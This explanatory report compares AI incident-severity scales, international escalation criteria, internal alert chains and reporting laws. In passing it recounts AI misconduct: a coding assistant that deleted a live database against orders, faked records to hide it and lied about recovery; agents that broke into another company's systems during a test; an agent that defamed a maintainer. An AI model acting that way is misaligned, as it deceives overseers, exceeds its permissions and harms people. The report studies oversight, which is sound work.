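One case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe fits two levels. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after its operators had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming), along with concealment and real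 damage, which suggests level 4. The table in their report separates the criteria with semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether a case must meet all of the criteria in the first group or just one. If one is enough, this incident at a single company would put the whole world at level 4.

The authors take no formal position on which level the world had reached in February 2026, a question they describe as outside their research. However, they report incidents in deployed systems as well as in laboratories, which rules out levels 0 and 1 under their criteria. The level was therefore at least 2, and it was 4 if meeting one criterion is enough.

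The attack on Hugging Face five months later fits the scale badly for another reason. On this scale, behaviour in a controlled evaluation counts as a sign of low risk, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's live systems while taking a test. The distinction between research and production is a useful measure of danger only if the research stays contained.

These levels describe the whole field, much as a national terrorism threat level describes a country, so a company cannot use them to grade its own incident. The industry might be at level 3 when a particular developer has no problems, or at level 2 when that developer has lost a model's weights. A company could still use the general level as background, for example by investigating weaker signals when it is high. For grading single events, the paper suggests a different kind of model, the US government's Cyber Incident Severity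 Schema.

### Eight criteria for an international response

The framework that Gomez and colleagues published in April 2026 grades individual incidents only to decide whether they need an international response. It has three outcomes: "escalate" mobilises that response, "alert" means sending information or support, and "discard" means no international action is needed. Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight. They dropped the intentions of the people involved, for instance, because responders can rarely establish them in the first hours and don't need them to make the decision.

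| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If clearly not, discard; if unclear, keep the case and investigate |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | If not, discard; the authors propose no exclusions |
| 3 | Does an immediate escalation condition apply? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a broader pattern? | If so, assess the related incidents together |
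| 5 | Is there harm in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does the incident's spread require international coordination? | If so, escalate; some milder cases lead to an alert |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences across borders? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Was there a serious near miss that other systems could repeat? | If so, alert; if not, discard |

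The framework uses nearly all the measures discussed above, but one at a time. Step 1 concerns confidence, step 5 harm done, step 6 spread, step 7 reversibility and step 8 possible harm. Several of these steps can lead to escalation on their own, and the outcome means the same thing whichever step leads to it. This avoids most of the problems with a mixed scale.

Three conditions lead to escalation at step 3 even if no harm has been confirmed. The first is that an AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier, and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained. The third is that the developer cannot confirm that it can intervene in, correct or shut down a system or a network of agents. These conditions are on the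 list because there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. The International Health Regulations have a similar rule, under which a single case of smallpox must be reported to the WHO whatever its severity.

The third condition puts the burden of proof on the developer. A company that has merely lost track of its agents would have to escalate until it showed that it could stop them.

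Step 4 groups incidents that share a cause and fall within a set period. The period is about 30 days for a technical cause such as a common model, 60 days for a similar kind of deployment or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, which takes longest to notice. Step 5 then treats the group as one incident and applies a severity scale from MIT, which runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories of harm. This step requires a score of 4 or 5 in at least one category.

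An incident escalates at step 6 if harm is confirmed in two countries. It also escalates if harm is still spreading across borders and either containing it requires action in another country or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it becomes an alert.

A near miss passes the gate at step 8 only if it would have reached severity 4 or 5 had it not been averted, and if the same failure could plausibly affect other developers' systems or other countries. A near miss caused by one company's peculiar set-up is therefore discarded. The authors say they have not settled how to treat borderline cases. Harm can be prevented by a safety control that worked as planned or by luck, but only a lucky escape shows that the controls were inadequate.

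### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten documented incidents, and varied the details of each to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people, including minors, without consent | Escalate |
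| Moltbook left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users in many countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An autonomous agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
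| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used generative AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The framework worked best on separate, severe events where the AI system's role was easy to trace, such as the espionage case. Two other results conflict with the published rules. The authors propose no exclusions at step 2, yet they discarded the military case as out of scope. They estimated its severity at 5 and thought it would have been the most serious case in the set. They suggest that such cases could be referred to another body. The ricin plot was also discarded, although under step 1 assessors should keep a case while AI's role is unclear.

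The paper gives two accounts of why the Grok case escalated. In one passage, the severity test at step 5 triggered the escalation once the harm from all the images was added up. Users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. In another passage, neither the Grok case nor the chatbot case reached severity 4 in any category, and both escalated because the harm crossed borders. The paper explains the second account more fully. The MIT scale defines severe harm through tangible outcomes and barely covers distress or humiliation. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining categories. The scale also doesn't count harm to children as more serious than the same harm to adults. The paper concludes that the severity test hardly functions for psychological harm and large-scale manipulation.

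Five of the ten incidents were escalated, but this can't be treated as a success rate because there was no independent set of right answers to compare it with. The people who made the judgements also picked the incidents, choosing them for variety, and they accept that other assessors might decide differently. The last two incidents in the table also overlap, because they share an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The exercise is more useful for showing where the questions are hard to answer.

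### Why rules miss serious incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared the ten cases with existing laws and found three design patterns that can leave serious incidents undetected or misclassified. The most dangerous is probably requiring confirmed harm. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, which the developer may never learn about. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident to find the types most exposed to this problem. SB 53 does have one trigger that requires no actual harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

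Rating each incident alone misses harm that builds up across many. A single fake image might rate 2 or 3, while millions of them might rate 4 or 5. European financial regulation already requires firms to combine related computer failures over six months. AI developers could do the same for their own models, but only a body that receives reports from all of them could see a pattern across several companies. Even that body would have missed the Russian influence campaign, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found it.

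Some alert levels depend on legal wording that nobody can apply quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, but an engineer on night duty cannot work out whether one has occurred. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on measurable criteria to use in place of such wording, and trying them out in exercises based on real cases.

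A shorter paper on the same tests describes a fourth pattern, in which rules written for separate events are applied to continuous harm. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A product used all over the world will always meet a test for harm across borders, so the alert would be permanent and people would soon ignore it. The paper proposes copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could, for example, treat 0.07 per cent as its baseline and raise the alert level at 0.1 per cent. But setting the baseline means deciding how much harm is normal, and at present each developer decides that for itself.

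### One incident under both schemes

The case of the software maintainer shows how far the two schemes can differ. In February 2026 an AI agent offered a change to a software project, and the volunteer in charge rejected it. The agent then researched him and publicly defamed him, though nobody had told it to. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model behind it.

Gomez and colleagues classify this as an alert, probably under their near-miss gate, because the same behaviour in another agent could do much more damage. AI was clearly a cause, and the harm to one man's reputation was real but well below severity 4. The attack was not spreading to other countries, so steps 6 and 7 did not apply.

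On the scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the case is level 2, an isolated incident in a deployed system. It is level 4 if one criterion is enough and reputational damage counts as measurable harm. In practice the case might not change the level at all, since other isolated incidents had already occurred. This scale measures how common such agents have become, while governments can use the other scheme to decide whether to pass on a warning about this agent.

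The espionage case, by contrast, went straight to "escalate" in the international framework but would probably not register on the loss-of-control scale, because the hackers controlled the agent and it was doing what they wanted.

Step 3 also requires interpretation, even though its trigger is fixed. Because the operator was unknown, nobody could confirm that anyone was able to shut down the maintainer's attacker. Read literally, the third condition would have required escalation. The authors evidently read it more narrowly, perhaps because it refers to the developer and not to the operator.

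### How many levels, and who judges

More levels allow finer distinctions but also add boundaries for people to disagree about. The loss-of-control scale has five boundaries and the international framework has two. An extra level is worth having only if people act differently at that level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attach no specific measures to their levels, so for now it matters little whether the world is at level 2 or 3. For a company's own alerts, three or four levels above normal would probably be enough if each has its own actions.

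Fixed triggers are quick to apply and hard to dispute. European financial rules, for example, use figures such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption to class a computer failure as major. The drawback is that nearly identical incidents can be classed differently. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, so an accident that seriously injures exactly 50 people does not meet the casualty threshold. A company that knows the threshold may also be tempted to count in a way that stays below it.

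Judgement works better than fixed triggers for events that no one foresaw, but the level then depends heavily on who is judging. The loss-of-control scale uses words like "sporadic" and "widespread" without defining them numerically, so two careful analysts could differ by a whole level. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI incident, developers hold almost all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. A developer that grades its own incident likewise has an incentive to grade it low. One way to combine the methods is to have fixed triggers set a minimum level, which staff can use their judgement to raise but never lower.

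Responders should also be able to skip levels when raising an alert. Under the international framework, an incident that meets a condition at step 3 escalates at once without first being an alert. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, but their criteria do not require level 4 to come before level 5. If a company made staff go up one level at a time and each approval took half an hour, getting from level 1 to level 5 would take two hours. In the American stock market crash of May 2010, which Gomez and colleagues cite as an example of events moving faster than institutions, nearly a trillion dollars in value briefly disappeared within 15 minutes.

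### Setting a level before the facts are known

Responders who wait for the facts are in effect choosing a low level in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues recommend starting from the worst case that the first reports allow and revising it later. They apply this to irreversibility, which they score as D, from 0 when people can undo all of the change to 1 when they can undo none of it. Responders estimate D separately for each of the four layers of recovery, from containment to the state of society. If nobody can regain control, D is also 1 for the technical and social layers, because people cannot repair a system they cannot direct.

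The argument for starting high comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when damage may be permanent and its consequences are uncertain, keeping options open until better information arrives has value. Starting high does this because a level that proves too high can be lowered the next day, whereas responders who start too low may miss the only hours when action would have worked.

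Whether it is better to start high depends on how likely an alert is to be grave and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a day of unnecessary precautions does 1 unit of harm, and starting too low in a grave incident does 50. If one alert in ten is grave, starting low does 5 units of harm on average, so it is better to start high. If one in a hundred is grave, starting low does only half a unit of harm on average and is the better choice. The two choices are about equal when one alert in fifty, or 2 per cent, is grave. In the earlier example of a developer's monitor, about 2 per cent of the raw alerts were real, compared with about 46 per cent of those that passed a second filter. On these figures, it makes little difference whether the developer starts high on a raw alert, but the developer should clearly start high on one that has passed the filter.

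A provisional level can also stay in place for a long time. Gomez and colleagues expect responders to be able to judge containment within hours and control within days or weeks, but the technical state may take months and the effects on society may take years. A company that starts by assuming the worst case on all four would still be at its provisional level long after the technical work had ended, unless it had a rule for revising each estimate.

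### Whether either scheme says how a level comes down

Neither scheme has a rule for returning to a lower level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out criteria for each level, but these make it difficult to infer such a rule. Most of the criteria depend on what people have observed, with no time limit, so a documented case of deception in a deployed system still counts even if the developer has fixed the model and nothing similar has happened since. Under a strict reading, the level can only go up. A time limit, such as counting only incidents from the past year, would help, though a year without reported incidents might also mean that people had stopped looking.

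Gomez and colleagues also end their criteria and flowchart once an incident has its outcome. They expect later estimates to lead to a reassessment, but do not say who carries it out or what evidence would change "escalate" to "alert". The 30-, 60- and 90-day periods at step 4 do expire, but they determine only whether a new incident joins an older group.

The paper's nearest thing to an end point is a "target state", in which an incident counts as remedied even though some harm remains. The idea comes from the clean-up of polluted land, where regulators may accept some contamination depending on how the land will be used. It would suit AI incidents that nobody can fully undo, but the affected parties may disagree about what is acceptable. A country might decide that its AI systems work well enough despite some disinformation in their training data, while its neighbours have to live with the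 effects and cannot examine or repair the systems.

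## How an alert moves up inside a company

A responder can usually take only some of the actions that a high alert level calls for. She may be able to cut one agent off from the network, but halting a costly training run or withdrawing a product normally requires someone more senior, so the alert has to move up the company. It can stop at any point on the way. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, got no further than the staff on call.

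### Five reporting points

An alert typically goes from the on-call responder to the incident lead, who directs the response, and then to the executives responsible for safety, the chief executive and the board. The table's 30-minute limit for the responder comes from OpenAI's August rule for its most severe automated alerts. The other limits are invented, because companies publish very few.

| Reporting point | What it decides | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
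|---|---|---|---|
| On-call responder | Whether the alert is false, and whether to pause the activity | 30 minutes | The activity pauses and the alert goes to the incident lead |
| Incident lead | The alert level, and which systems to isolate | 30 minutes | The alert goes to safety leadership at its provisional level |
| Safety leadership | Whether to stop a training run or restrict a model across the company | 1 hour | The pause continues and the alert goes to the chief executive |
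| Chief executive | Whether to withdraw a product, delay a release or accept the remaining risk | 4 hours | A named deputy decides, and the alert goes to the board |
| Board, or its safety committee | Whether management's response is adequate, and whether to overrule it | 24 hours | All measures stay in force |

If nobody answered at the first four points, the board would hear of the alert after six hours. In OpenAI's replay of the July attack, the monitors alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the break-in, so even this slow chain would have given the board about a day to act. Other incidents may be over in minutes. The people at the bottom of the chain, who are on duty and looking at the logs, should therefore have the authority to pause an activity. More senior staff can then decide whether to extend, widen or end the pause. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time, but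 staff can stop an agent without first reaching the chief executive.

Directors usually have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so a board needs a special arrangement for urgent alerts. It can name one director to take the calls and a substitute for when that director is unavailable, and the full committee can meet later.

### Dismissals, silence and order

The simplest chain lets each person dismiss an alert. This protects senior people from false alarms, but one tired or ambitious manager can end an alert that everyone below took seriously. Alternatively, each person can comment on an alert but not dismiss it. An incident lead who suspects that a badly configured test caused the alert adds a note saying so, and the alert continues upwards with the note attached.

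If people in the chain may only comment on alerts, none get lost through bad judgement, but the people at the top receive all of them. In the earlier example of a developer with two filters, the staff had nearly 20 alerts a day, about half of them false. No chief executive would read that many carefully for long. A company can get most of the benefit by letting anyone in the chain dismiss a low-level alert with a written reason, but only comment on a high-level one. Someone outside the chain can also review a random sample of the dismissals, much as OpenAI reviews a sample of the traffic that its probes do not flag.

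A company needs a rule for what happens when someone does not respond to an alert. Suppose the incident lead is on a long flight. If the alert cannot move on without her response, it stops as if she had dismissed it, although nobody decided to and the records show no decision. Alternatively, a timer can send the alert to the next person after half an hour. The main drawback is that people can avoid an awkward decision by letting the timer run out. A company can discourage this by recording every expired timer and asking the person afterwards why they did not respond.

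The company can also tell everyone at once instead of in turn. This saves hours and stops any one person from keeping an alert from the others. But each person may assume someone else is handling it, or two people may give conflicting orders. It works better if the message names one person who must decide and copies in the rest. They can then step in if that person does nothing.

### The arithmetic of a chain

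Suppose four people in turn must forward an alert before it reaches the board, and each forwards 90 per cent of the true alerts they receive. The board then receives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of the true alerts. About a third are lost even though nobody in the chain is especially careless.

A bypass, such as a telephone number that lets any employee reach a director, can recover some of the alerts that the chain loses. If it works half the time, independently of the chain, it delivers half of the lost 34 per cent and raises the total to 83 per cent. A rule that an alert moves up automatically when someone doesn't respond does nearly as well. If half of each person's failures are silences and half are dismissals, the rule raises the share of alerts that gets past each person to 95 per cent.

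| Design | True alerts that reach the board |
|---|---|
| Four people in turn | 66% |
| Four people in turn, and silence passes the alert on | 81% |
| Four people in turn, with an independent bypass | 83% |
| Four people in turn, with both | 91% |
| Four people at once, any of whom can take the alert to the board | 99.99% |

The last design looks best if false alarms are ignored, but it sends the board many more of them than the chain does. If each person would wrongly forward 20 per cent of false alerts, the chain of four passes less than 0.2 per cent of them to the board. When all four people hear at once and any of them can go to the board, 59 per cent get through.

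These figures also assume that people fail independently, and people in the same company often do not. Suppose that each of the four forwards 97.5 per cent of true alerts in ordinary weeks, but only 60 per cent in the one week in five before a launch, when everybody wants the model released. Each person still forwards 90 per cent on average, but the chain delivers 90 per cent of true alerts in ordinary weeks and 13 per cent in the weeks before a launch.

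If alerts are spread evenly over the year, the share that gets through the chain rises from 66 to 75 per cent, because when several people fail on the same alert, the company loses one alert instead of several. But serious alerts may well be more common before a launch, when staff are testing a new model hard. If half of them came in launch weeks, only about 52 per cent would get through.

Shared pressure weakens the bypass more. A bypass that works half the time in every week raises delivery in launch weeks from 13 to 56 per cent. If the people who answer it also want the launch, it might work 60 per cent of the time in ordinary weeks and 10 per cent in launch weeks. It would still work half the time overall, but it would raise delivery in launch weeks to only 22 per cent. A bypass is therefore most valuable if it leads to someone whose pay and position do not depend on the launch.

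A company's structure affects how independent these people are. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, OpenAI put its safety department under a vice-president of research and safety shortly after releasing its GPT-5.6 model. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in development and launch decisions. That may well make the models safer, but an executive responsible for both research and safety has a stake in the work an alert would interrupt.

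The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI disputes this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### What companies have published

Most of what outsiders know about how alerts move up inside AI companies comes from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all twelve. The frameworks mainly cover planned decisions, such as whether a model with dangerous abilities is ready for release, and give less detail about what happens during unexpected incidents.

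OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two thresholds for a model's abilities, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

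In the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues examined, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made the decision. They passed their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board of four senior officers, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk.

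Amazon comes closest to telling several people at once. If a model exceeds one of the company's thresholds, the team that tested it tells the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. At least two of them do not run the team that built the model, which makes it harder for one person who wants the model launched to hold up the report.

Outsiders cannot always tell who would receive an alert. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

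Thresholds can also depend on wording that the company interprets. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards against misalignment when its GPT-5.3-Codex model reached High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), which it said the model had not shown. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to meet that condition. Such a condition is a poor trigger for an urgent alert because people can argue for months about whether it has been met.

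The frameworks give little detail on how the top of the escalation chain works during an incident. In July, OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* announced that the company would go over the case with the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee after completing its own review. The statement does not specify whether either body had heard about the attack earlier. A board that receives only the finished review gets it too late to help stop the incident, though it can still learn from what happened.

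Companies seldom publish their on-call rotas. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers only the first step of the chain, and the August rules set no comparable time limits for the chief executive or the board.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scores 0 if it does not mention the matter, 25 for sparse detail, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps. Scores of 10, 90 and 100 cover the extremes. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first assessed the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the assessment.

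Three of those criteria matter most here. One is whether the framework describes in detail what the company will do in an incident, including how it will reduce harm and share information. The other two are whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk and whether staff can safely speak up.

| Company | Escalation procedures | Board committee | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | 0% | 10% |
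| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median score for escalation procedures is 25 per cent. The companies do much better on planned decisions, and ten of the twelve score at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. No company scores well in all three columns. NVIDIA has the best-described response to an incident but offers staff almost no protected way to challenge it. OpenAI has a strong board committee, but its framework gives few details of how news of an incident would reach that committee.

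The grades are based on written frameworks, so a company would score well for a detailed framework even if it ignored it, and badly for a vague one even if its night staff handled alerts very well. The escalation criterion does not include time limits or a way to stand down, so even a perfect score would not guarantee either. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, helped G42 write its framework.

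Several of the documents have changed. The scores for Anthropic rest on version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which committed the company to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic explained its reasons at length. An executive there who receives a serious alert now has more freedom to continue rather than pause. The paper had already marked xAI down because the company replaced firm commitments with "may" in August 2025.

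In August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, on which its scores are based, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening safeguards throughout training: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI also promised to centralise its incident response. That would address the main weakness of early July, when different teams each held part of the evidence, but it would also create a single point of failure.

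### How staff can go around the chain

If someone blocks an employee's alert, the employee needs another way to raise it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was among the most detailed in describing one. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that might discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

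G42 likewise accepts anonymous reports, and Microsoft offers anonymity and protection from retaliation through its existing channels for raising concerns. xAI's framework extends protection to employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy, but Stelling and colleagues found no commitment against retaliation in it.

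Most of these channels are for reporting rule-breaking, which makes them less useful in an emergency. On 27 June, an engineer who thought the hacking test should stop might have had no breach to report, only a disagreement with the staff on call. An anonymous mailbox that a compliance officer opens on Monday would have been too slow, because she would have needed an answer within minutes from someone with the authority to pause the test.

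Companies also have to decide when staff may use the bypass. Making staff wait for a refusal or an expired timer gives the people in the chain a fair chance to act, but the employee loses time. If staff can use it whenever they like, senior people will hear more false alarms and the incident lead may not know what others are doing. A sensible default is to let anyone use it immediately, with a copy to the incident lead unless the complaint is about her.

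People won't use even a well-designed bypass if they expect it to end their careers. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a closed meeting of experts in December 2025, recommends that companies set up protected routes outside the normal management hierarchy. It also urges legislators to extend whistleblower protection to hazards that have not yet caused harm, and to make clear that a confidentiality agreement cannot stop anyone from reporting a hazard to the competent authorities. The extension to hazards is especially important for near misses, because an employee who reports one has no injury or loss to point to. California's SB 53 already combines incident reporting with whistleblower protection.

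### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work inside a company give alerts another way around management. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements that give independent evaluators roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its own agents. After the July attack, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting such evaluators.

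An evaluator who finds something serious has to know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues compare four options.

| Route | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No formal route | The developer can use its existing procedures, so it may agree to take part more readily | Serious findings may never reach a decision-maker, and evaluators have no recourse if the response is poor |
| A senior employee responsible for safety | A named person is accountable for the response, with little extra bureaucracy | That person may play down difficult findings or lack the authority to act on them |
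| The board or another oversight body | Evaluators can go past management to people who may be able to compel action | It works only with clear thresholds and a body that is independent and powerful enough |
| A government body | Officials may be able to investigate and order remedies when the company will not act | The developer faces legal and reputational risks, and may refuse to host evaluators voluntarily |

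METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal route for passing findings up the company. Even so, when METR found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But a company loses little by fixing a bug, and doing so embarrasses almost nobody. A formal route becomes important when the evaluator's finding would delay a launch, and the pilot did not test such a case.

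Charnock and colleagues recommend combining the routes. Findings would go first to the senior employee, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or another oversight body. A government body would be added later for particularly serious cases in which the company's governance had failed, such as possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety. They accept that this last step will be hard to arrange while participation is voluntary. They also don't define what is serious enough to go to the board, which is a large gap because developers and evaluators are most likely to disagree about that.

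By the earlier arithmetic, evaluators are a good bypass only if they do not share the company's pressures. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer or payments that depend on their findings. They also mention rotating staff between reviews and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with the developer. These measures reduce evaluators' dependence on the developer but do not remove it, because an evaluator organisation still needs the developer's permission to return. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to have whistleblower protection against both their own employer and the developer. They consider this particularly important where nobody has agreed a route outside the company, or where the agreed process fails.

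Evaluators who visit for three weeks are absent for most incidents, and may not learn until their next visit that the company ignored their warning. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour a continuous presence. American nuclear regulators already keep at least two resident inspectors at every plant. A resident evaluator could take an employee's urgent call on the day of the incident, but could act on it only if her agreement with the developer allowed her to.

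### What exercises have tested

Response capacity "exists on paper only", according to a heading in the report on an expert meeting that The Future Society held in London during the Athens Roundtable. The 36 experts came from governments, companies, universities and civil society in 12 countries. Many organisations have incident plans, but staff may never have practised them or may have forgotten their training. Advances in AI can make a procedure obsolete before anyone uses it. Teams may not know which other teams they depend on, and may never have tested their communication channels under realistic conditions. In aviation and nuclear safety, practice exercises are mandatory and routine.

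The experts based this on their own judgement, not on watching companies respond to a simulated incident, and the organisers caution that the report's points do not represent a consensus. Still, the events of the following summer fit the description fairly well. OpenAI had security tools, staff on call and a board committee, but its responders twice dealt with a local problem without seeing the larger one.

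Most published tests concern the beginning of the chain. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring and OpenAI's replay of the July attack both tested whether dangerous behaviour would raise an alert. Gomez and colleagues tested how assessors would classify an alert by applying their criteria to ten past incidents. NVIDIA has committed to regular safety drills that stress-test its emergency plans, but the commitment is not evidence of how the drills went. The September escape was a real test of OpenAI's responders, but it provides little evidence of how quickly anyone more senior would have answered.

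Drills could measure the forwarding rate assumed in the calculation above. A company could send unannounced test alerts through the chain, some of them at night and some just before a launch, and count how many each person forwarded. It would need many alerts, because someone who forwarded 18 out of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. People who knew that drills were under way would also probably answer faster than usual.

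None of the tests described here included a stand-down. An exercise could easily add one by continuing after the imaginary agent has stopped. The players would have to work out who may lower the alert level, what evidence that person needs, and what to do if the agent starts again an hour after the all-clear. Similarly, The Future Society recommends that governments have emergency powers with explicit thresholds for activating them, but does not recommend a threshold for ending them.

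## How an alert reaches regulators, other developers and governments

If an AI agent breaks into a server, the company that runs the agent can stop it, but only the server's owner can change the passwords, so the owner usually needs the alert first. A regulator can demand more information, and other developers can check whether their own models behave the same way. If the harm is spreading, a national emergency body can coordinate hospitals, banks or power companies. If the harm crosses a border, foreign governments have to act.

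The order can change. A company that suspects its model has helped someone make a pathogen should call the authorities before it has identified a victim. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before the developer did.

### Duties in California, Europe and New York

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to a public authority. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Code, which covers serious incidents in Commitment 9, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

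| | California, SB 53 | EU Code, Commitment 9 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Companies that have signed up to the commitment | AI developers covered by the act |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger to life, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services |
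| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Becoming aware that the model was involved | Determining that an incident has occurred (December 2025 wording) |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Follow-up reports | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | Not confirmed |
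| What closes the matter | The reporting section is silent | The company has adopted corrective measures | Not confirmed |
| Who decides that | The reporting section is silent | In effect the company | Not confirmed |

The Californian rules come from the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies do not always publish that figure, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January.

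Under SB 53, the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. It does not have to cover what the developer has done about the problem. Members of the public can also report through a confidential portal linked from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page.

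The EU Code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires much more. The first report must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. A root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses can come later. If the company doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report.

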